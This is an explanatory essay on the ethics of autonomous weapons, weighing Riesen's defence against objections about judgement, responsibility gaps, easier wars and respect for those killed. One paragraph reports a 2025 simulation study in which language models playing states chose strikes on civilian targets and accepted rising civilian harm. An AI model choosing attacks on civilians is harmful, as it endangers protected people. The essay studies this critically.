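A defender of AWS could reply that killing is sometimes necessary. Wood agrees, and accepts that necessity would not rule out lethal AWS if they were more effective. But the Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, so he thinks they would first have to demonstrate this advantage and show that the decision to kill must be left to the machine. In most cases, he says, the machine could request permission to kill from a human overseer. If there was no time for separate requests, the overseer could give blanket permission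 when the machine first detected an attack. If the overseer did not answer, the machine could still act, but not in ways predicted to be lethal.

The objection depends heavily on how good the machines are. Legs are small, moving targets, and a soldier shot in the leg may die or still be able to fire. Wood acknowledges the risk of death and accepts that some wounded fighters would remain useful to their side. His opponents have already promised exceptional accuracy, so he can assume it when arguing against them. Riesen promises only that the machines would be as good as drones, and machines of that standard might not be able to disable people reliably. Still, they would be expendable, and that alone would let them get closer and try nonlethal means first.

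Much of Wood's conclusion follows from Riesen's own second argument. Riesen expects machines to make nonlethal force obligatory more often, so he cannot treat lethal AWS as the normal replacement for drones. Lethal AWS may still be better than lethal drones, as he claims, but that matters only where nonlethal force would fail.

Riesen's case for research survives, and Wood supports it. Wood also opposes a blanket ban on AWS and thinks people should welcome nonlethal ones. They differ mainly over situations in which killing is necessary. Wood would have the machine ask a person for permission to kill, and Riesen could object that this returns the moral risk to a soldier. However, giving a machine blanket permission to kill is not very different from deciding to launch a lethal AWS, so the practical disagreement may be small. Wood's objection also doesn't give drones much of an advantage over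 AWS, because if a machine's expendability makes killing unnecessary, it does so whether the machine or a distant pilot chooses the target.

### Are today's weapons reliable enough?

Riesen leaves open whether engineers can solve the technical problems. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, another defence of AWS, recommends special standards of reliability for distinction and proportionality. Wood's later work shows why such standards are hard to write.

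In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and most often in a sandy desert. How well it works also depends on whether the user keeps it clean. Wood therefore asks whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user. By that standard, Riesen's comparison would have to match the crews' training as well as the missions.

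A predictable weapon can still hit the wrong target. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian one. It may perform very well away from civilian radars, but near an airport it could destroy the wrong installation while working exactly as designed. Wood blames the person who chose to use it there.

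Most AWS that exist or are in development attack objects such as missiles, tanks and ships, as Wood points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. These weapons could plausibly meet Riesen's condition in areas with few civilian vehicles or installations that resemble their targets. People are harder to classify. Wood says machines can already match uniforms and recognise clear gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. But in a civil war, a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by phone may look like any other civilian. Wood suggests a conservative targeting program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise, and Riesen thinks machines can be cautious in this way.

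Wood also describes an imaginary attack on a city command centre where five to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to use the autonomous drone. The drone would also pass Riesen's test when compared with the bomb, whose target a human chooses, but it might fail when compared with a remotely flown drone whose pilot could tell a mop from a rifle. Whether an AWS is reliable enough therefore depends on which weapon it would replace.

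Combat records can settle the question only if they show whether a human or the machine chose the targets. Wood reports broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. But the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) noted that it was unclear whether two drones used in that war, the Lancet and the Punisher, had ever operated fully autonomously, since a human normally supervises their missions. A successful strike by one of them could owe as much to the supervisor's judgement as to the machine.

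Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated international crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as the opposing states and chose military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. These results are a good reason not to let an off-the-shelf chatbot plan a war, but they do not measure how weapons perform in the field, since the models had no sensor data to interpret. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested.

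A military that tested an AWS by comparing it directly with drone crews would need to count missed enemies as well as dead civilians, because an AWS that never fired would kill no civilians but could not replace a drone.

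## Four objections to autonomous weapons and Riesen's replies

On the Blog of the APA, Riesen answers the objections that machines lack moral judgement and that safer weapons make wars more likely. He also denies that autonomous weapons would cause wrongful deaths for which nobody is responsible. He does not discuss the fourth objection there, that a machine selecting and killing a person is an affront to that person.

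### Moral judgement

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that nobody can reduce ethics to a list of rules. Any list, however long, will miss some cases, and a soldier needs judgement to handle them. For example, a wounded fighter may crawl towards a patrol with a rifle still slung on his back. A rule that defines surrender as raised hands would let the patrol shoot him, while a rule that protects anyone who crawls would also protect a man preparing an ambush. If a computer can only apply rules, better programming will never make it trustworthy in such cases.

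Riesen sees good reasons to deny that AI systems are products of discrete lists of rules, but his reply doesn't depend on those reasons. He could have pressed the point harder, because engineers train modern image recognition systems on examples, and nobody writes down rules for telling a tank from a lorry. Purves and colleagues could answer that learning from examples is still not moral judgement, but they would then need an argument that doesn't depend on rules.

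Riesen's main reply is that people supply the judgement. He regards an AWS as a system of human and mechanical parts that extends human decision-making. People decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how much collateral damage is acceptable in different circumstances. Whether the hardware and software can reliably carry out those decisions is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle by argument alone.

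Riesen also takes this view in his later work. He says in his *Curriculum Vitae* that his doctoral thesis traced objections to AWS to a picture of "killer robots" that neglects the people who design, test and operate them. *A sociotechnological-system approach to AI ethics* (2025) applies the same view to AI generally. He writes in its abstract on PhilPeople that algorithms need human input to achieve technological aims, and that discussions of autonomy and safety often overlook this. He also sees little evidence that safe AI requires machines that are moral agents, and thinks there are strong moral reasons not to create any.

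Riesen has a good answer to the claim that nobody could trust an autonomous weapon system. Even if ethics can't be written down as rules, people can often recognise a bad decision, much as examiners can mark essays without a formula for a good one. A military could give experienced officers and lawyers a thousand recorded encounters and compare their decisions with the machine's.

But judgements made in advance can go out of date. Suppose a commander decides at noon that destroying an ammunition lorry would justify risking two civilian deaths, and the AWS finds the lorry at three o'clock, when it is empty. The military advantage has mostly gone, so the same two deaths would now be excessive. The machine must either apply the old judgement or make a new one. This problem will arise more often as searches get longer and cover wider areas. Riesen's reply therefore works best for weapons such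 as Harpy, which look for one kind of object in a limited area.

One reader of Riesen's summary suggested that AWS could grow morally by practising missions billions of times in simulation. Riesen was reluctant to attribute virtues to machines, but agreed that simulation and learning from human feedback would both have a role. He also found it plausible to train machines from the bottom up, somewhat as children learn ethics. A machine trained this way might cope better with cases nobody foresaw, but it would no longer simply be carrying out judgements people had already made.

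Another question is whose judgements an AWS should carry out. *Aligning with Ideal Values*, Riesen's other 2025 paper, which he wrote with Mark Boespflug according to Texas A&M, proposes anchoring AI in moral expertise. Its abstract is about AI agents in general, but applied to weapons, the proposal would presumably give moral experts a say in how many civilian deaths an attack may risk, as the four ethicists had on Riesen's panel. However, experts disagree about proportionality, and the machine needs a single answer.

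Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons, which makes its acts morally deficient. Riesen could reply that the reasons belong to the commander who uses the weapon, just as they belong to the person who fires a missile. This reply is convincing if the commander knows what the weapon will attack, but less so if he releases it for a day to find targets he knows nothing about.

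### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case for a responsibility gap in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be blamed for what the aircraft did. The designers built it to learn and adapt, so they could not predict or control its behaviour. The commander is no more responsible for its actions than for those of a soldier who disobeys orders. The machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer, but if it can suffer, its life probably has moral value, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would have no moral advantage. Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and concludes that states must not use such weapons.

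Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too immature to be fully responsible for what they do. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison against him. They argue that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible when children in the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in Uganda, because they had armed the children and led them into it. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and lets them drive alone is also negligent, even though driving is permissible. Likewise, people who send out a machine that is only partly competent aren't excused from responsibility.

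Simpson and Müller then divide the blame using a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to reach given its value, its cost, and who would suffer if it failed. They begin with the example of a bridge and apply the same reasoning to weapons.

| What went wrong | Bridge | AWS | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone drives a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit | A commander uses the weapon outside its specified conditions | The user |
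| Bad engineering | The builder puts too much sand in the concrete | The weapon hits civilians more often than the tolerance level allows | The engineers |
| Bad regulation | The legal standard is laxer than morality requires | The regulator permits too many civilian deaths | The public authorities |
| None of these | A flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge | The weapon kills a civilian although everyone met a sound standard | Nobody |

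Riesen adopts this account and concludes that "there is no gap in responsibility". But Simpson and Müller, whom he cites, accept that there can be deaths for which nobody is to blame, and call this a "blameworthiness" gap. If a sound standard allowed an AWS to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, a single civilian death would not show that anyone had done wrong. Similarly, if it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, a single patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is defective. Its maker may owe that patient compensation without being to blame.

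Riesen could accept this gap without damaging his case. A death nobody is culpable for adds no moral risk, so such deaths would even support his argument about sparing soldiers. The gap would matter more to the victim's family, who might want someone to answer for the death. The gap is also acceptable only if the standard was sound and everyone met it, and somebody has to check both.

Much of the blame that Riesen wants to move off young soldiers would fall on contractors, but he admits that US law now shields them from liability. Human Rights Watch argues that it would also be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine whose workings he could not understand, and that suing its programmers would face obstacles. An engineer who skips a safety test is culpable even if nobody can sue him. But if nobody investigates, he has less reason to do the test, and Riesen's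 reliability condition depends on such tests.

Riesen thinks that lawyers, ethicists and engineers can work out new procedures for assigning responsibility. The philosopher Bartek Chomański is more doubtful. In Adam Mickiewicz University's *A Moral Bind?*, he introduces an article that faults philosophers for neglecting the institutional side of the question, including the incentives of the armed forces that would have to assign blame. After a wrongful killing, the military that bought the weapon might run the investigation, with the contractor supplying much of the technical evidence. Both would have a motive to blame the death on an unavoidable malfunction.

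Riesen's view of groups makes this harder. One reader asked whether responsibility in war belongs to whole political communities, in which case having fewer decision-makers would not reduce it. Riesen replied that a group can cause harm and be legally liable, but only individuals can be culpable. So it is not enough for him to blame a company. If a fault arose from hundreds of small, individually reasonable decisions, the weapon might fall below the required standard without anyone being culpable. Riesen could answer that somebody was in charge of testing the whole system and should have found the fault, which will often be true.

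His answer to Sparrow also creates a problem for his own argument. If an AWS extends human agency, then people, including the officers who launched it, do the killing. Simpson and Müller expect the blame for unjust killings by nearly autonomous machines to fall mainly on senior officers and politicians. Operators may also still feel some of the distress, if Alexander is right about moral enmeshment. Riesen can still say that fewer junior soldiers would be culpable. But if he relies on the human part of the system to answer critics who ask about judgement, he must also give it full weight when he counts the moral risk to soldiers.

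### Easier wars

If fewer soldiers die or come home traumatised, governments lose an important reason not to go to war. Riesen quotes Amoroso and Tamburrini, who predict that military operations without democratic checks would become more likely, as would breaches of the ban on the use of force. This objection becomes stronger the better AWS protect soldiers from death and trauma, as Riesen wants them to.

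Riesen replies that the objection applies equally to drones, so anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones can't use the objection against AWS. He adds that it applies to any technology that makes fighting safer. Body armour and field hospitals also make war less deadly for the side that has them, and few people would give them up for that reason. Riesen asks for a serious argument that AWS would be "altogether different" from earlier technologies in this respect.

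That standard is too high, because critics need to show only that AWS would add to the effect. Riesen's own case for AWS suggests that they would. Much of the harm that drone warfare still does to the side using it is the crews' trauma and guilt, which Riesen expects AWS to reduce. AWS could also remove the limit set by the number of trained crews, so a government with too few to fight two small wars at once might be able to fight both.

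Simpson and Müller, who defend the use of AWS, still call the objection serious. They add that AWS could undermine attempts to encourage soldiers to refuse to fight in unjust wars. This concern is separate from the worry about making war safer, and it distinguishes AWS from drones. Drone crews can refuse to take part in an invasion they think is wrong, whereas with AWS only the smaller number of people who launch and maintain the weapons can refuse. Riesen defends these weapons only for just wars, but once a government has them, it can use them in unjust wars too.

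Even if autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, a government still needs a just cause and must first try reasonable alternatives. If it attacks because attacking has become easier, the government is at fault. People negotiating a treaty, however, have to consider what governments are likely to do as well as what they ought to do. Autonomous weapons could also encourage some good interventions. A state that would not risk its troops to help a country under invasion might send autonomous weapons instead, with less danger of being drawn into the war.

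Riesen is right that the size of the effect is an empirical question, but his replies don't settle it because he offers no evidence that the effect would be small.

### Respect for those killed

Under the usual rules of war, enemy soldiers have no grounds to complain that someone is trying to kill them, but they might still object to the method. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person should express an attitude to that person and not just to the situation. He used this mainly to explain whom an army may attack, and Sparrow applies it to weapons as well. A machine has no attitude to anyone, so it might select and kill a soldier whom no human has considered as a person.

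Sparrow has since conceded that the case for calling AWS evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed. He still thinks it is strong enough to support a ban on both developing and using them, which conflicts with Riesen's case for research.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz make the related argument that AWS make killing systematic, and that systematic killing has in the past encouraged people to value their victims less and to lose their sense of themselves as moral agents. Arkin considers machines' lack of anger an advantage, but Renic and Schwarz answer that some of history's worst killing was also dispassionate.

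Saving lives does not answer this objection, because even if AWS halved the number of enemy deaths, the soldiers they did kill would have the same complaint. Riesen does not reply to it in his summary, but other defenders of AWS have offered replies.

Simpson and Müller argue that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. Gunners kill people they never see, yet hardly anyone now thinks artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face. For now, some soldiers might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a person to a lower risk of being killed by a machine. Simpson and Müller compare them to shoppers who would rather pay more overall than have part of the price go to tax. They expect this aversion to fade as people get used to robots, just as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

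It may well fade, but that would not show it was mistaken. People can become used to a practice because it was harmless or because they have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Armies had long been familiar with anti-personnel mines when states agreed to ban them in 1997, although the main reason for the ban was the harm to civilians. Artillery also differs from some AWS in that a person decides to fire at a particular place and time.

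Heller replies that critics of AWS have too flattering a picture of people at war. He examines the claims that only humans have morality, suffer, take risks and can kill with dignity. He argues that bias, fear and anger distort soldiers' decisions, and he thinks it is "only a matter of time" before AWS comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

Renic and Schwarz answer that Heller criticizes selectively and overstates his charges. They know of no criticism of AWS that depends on people at war being mostly good, and say that few critics think killing is legitimate only if the killer risks his own life. They also say that critics understand the difference between a weapon's autonomy and free will.

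Heller weakens any argument that assumes soldiers usually kill with care and compassion. A frightened soldier who fires into a dark room hardly considers the person inside. But Nagel's principle concerns how people ought to treat one another, so soldiers' frequent failure to follow it does not refute it. Critics also have to explain why AWS are worse than the bombs and shells that armies already use on people they cannot see. They might say that a soldier, unlike a machine, could have shown respect and deserves blame for not doing so. Whether that difference matters morally is still disputed, and a better safety record for AWS would not settle the question.

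Perišić (2025) points out that people can oppose a total ban without believing that AWS are compatible with human dignity, since they may prefer another solution. She considers whether requiring meaningful human control could help the two sides agree. Under this compromise, the person controlling each attack would again bear some of the burden that Riesen wants to remove.

The objection has little force against a Harpy that attacks unoccupied radars or Canning's machine for sawing up rifles, and most force against a weapon that targets infantry. Even then, saving enough lives could outweigh it, unless respect is an absolute requirement rather than one moral reason among others.

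### Who has to prove what

Riesen says arguments for a ban must outweigh his reasons for AWS, which he calls a "high moral hill" for his opponents to overcome. This demand is fair for research, because his reasons for research require only that it have a decent chance of success. People who want to stop it should therefore explain why that chance isn't worth taking.

It is less fair when applied to use. Opponents of using a given weapon have nothing to outweigh until somebody shows that it meets the reliability condition. Meeting that condition would not settle every moral question, because an army that invades a peaceful neighbour can obey all the rules on distinction and proportionality and still wrongly kill thousands of the neighbour's soldiers.

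Simpson and Müller set a stricter standard for AWS than Riesen does. They require the weapons to pose a lower risk of unjust death to civilians than an all-human army would, and to make that risk as low as is technologically feasible. An AWS that only matched drones would fail the second condition if a better sensor could halve the number of civilians it killed. They present these as necessary conditions, so a weapon that met both might still be wrong to use for other reasons.

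Simpson and Müller also care about how the risk is distributed. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths, one in the larger group and ten in the smaller. They still find the second policy objectionable, because it puts a million people in greater danger for the benefit of everyone else.

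An AWS that met Riesen's condition on average but did worse than drones in towns would treat the people living there in the same way. Simpson and Müller would rule this out, because they require precautions that can be justified to each person affected. They accept soldiers gaining more safety than civilians do, provided civilians are safer too.

Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban". Governments would have to set the tolerance level, test each type of weapon and license it before use, because the civilians at risk have not consented. This puts the burden of proof for use on the states and companies that want the weapons. That is also more practical, because they hold most of the test records, and critics outside the armed forces could rarely prove a weapon unreliable without seeing those records.
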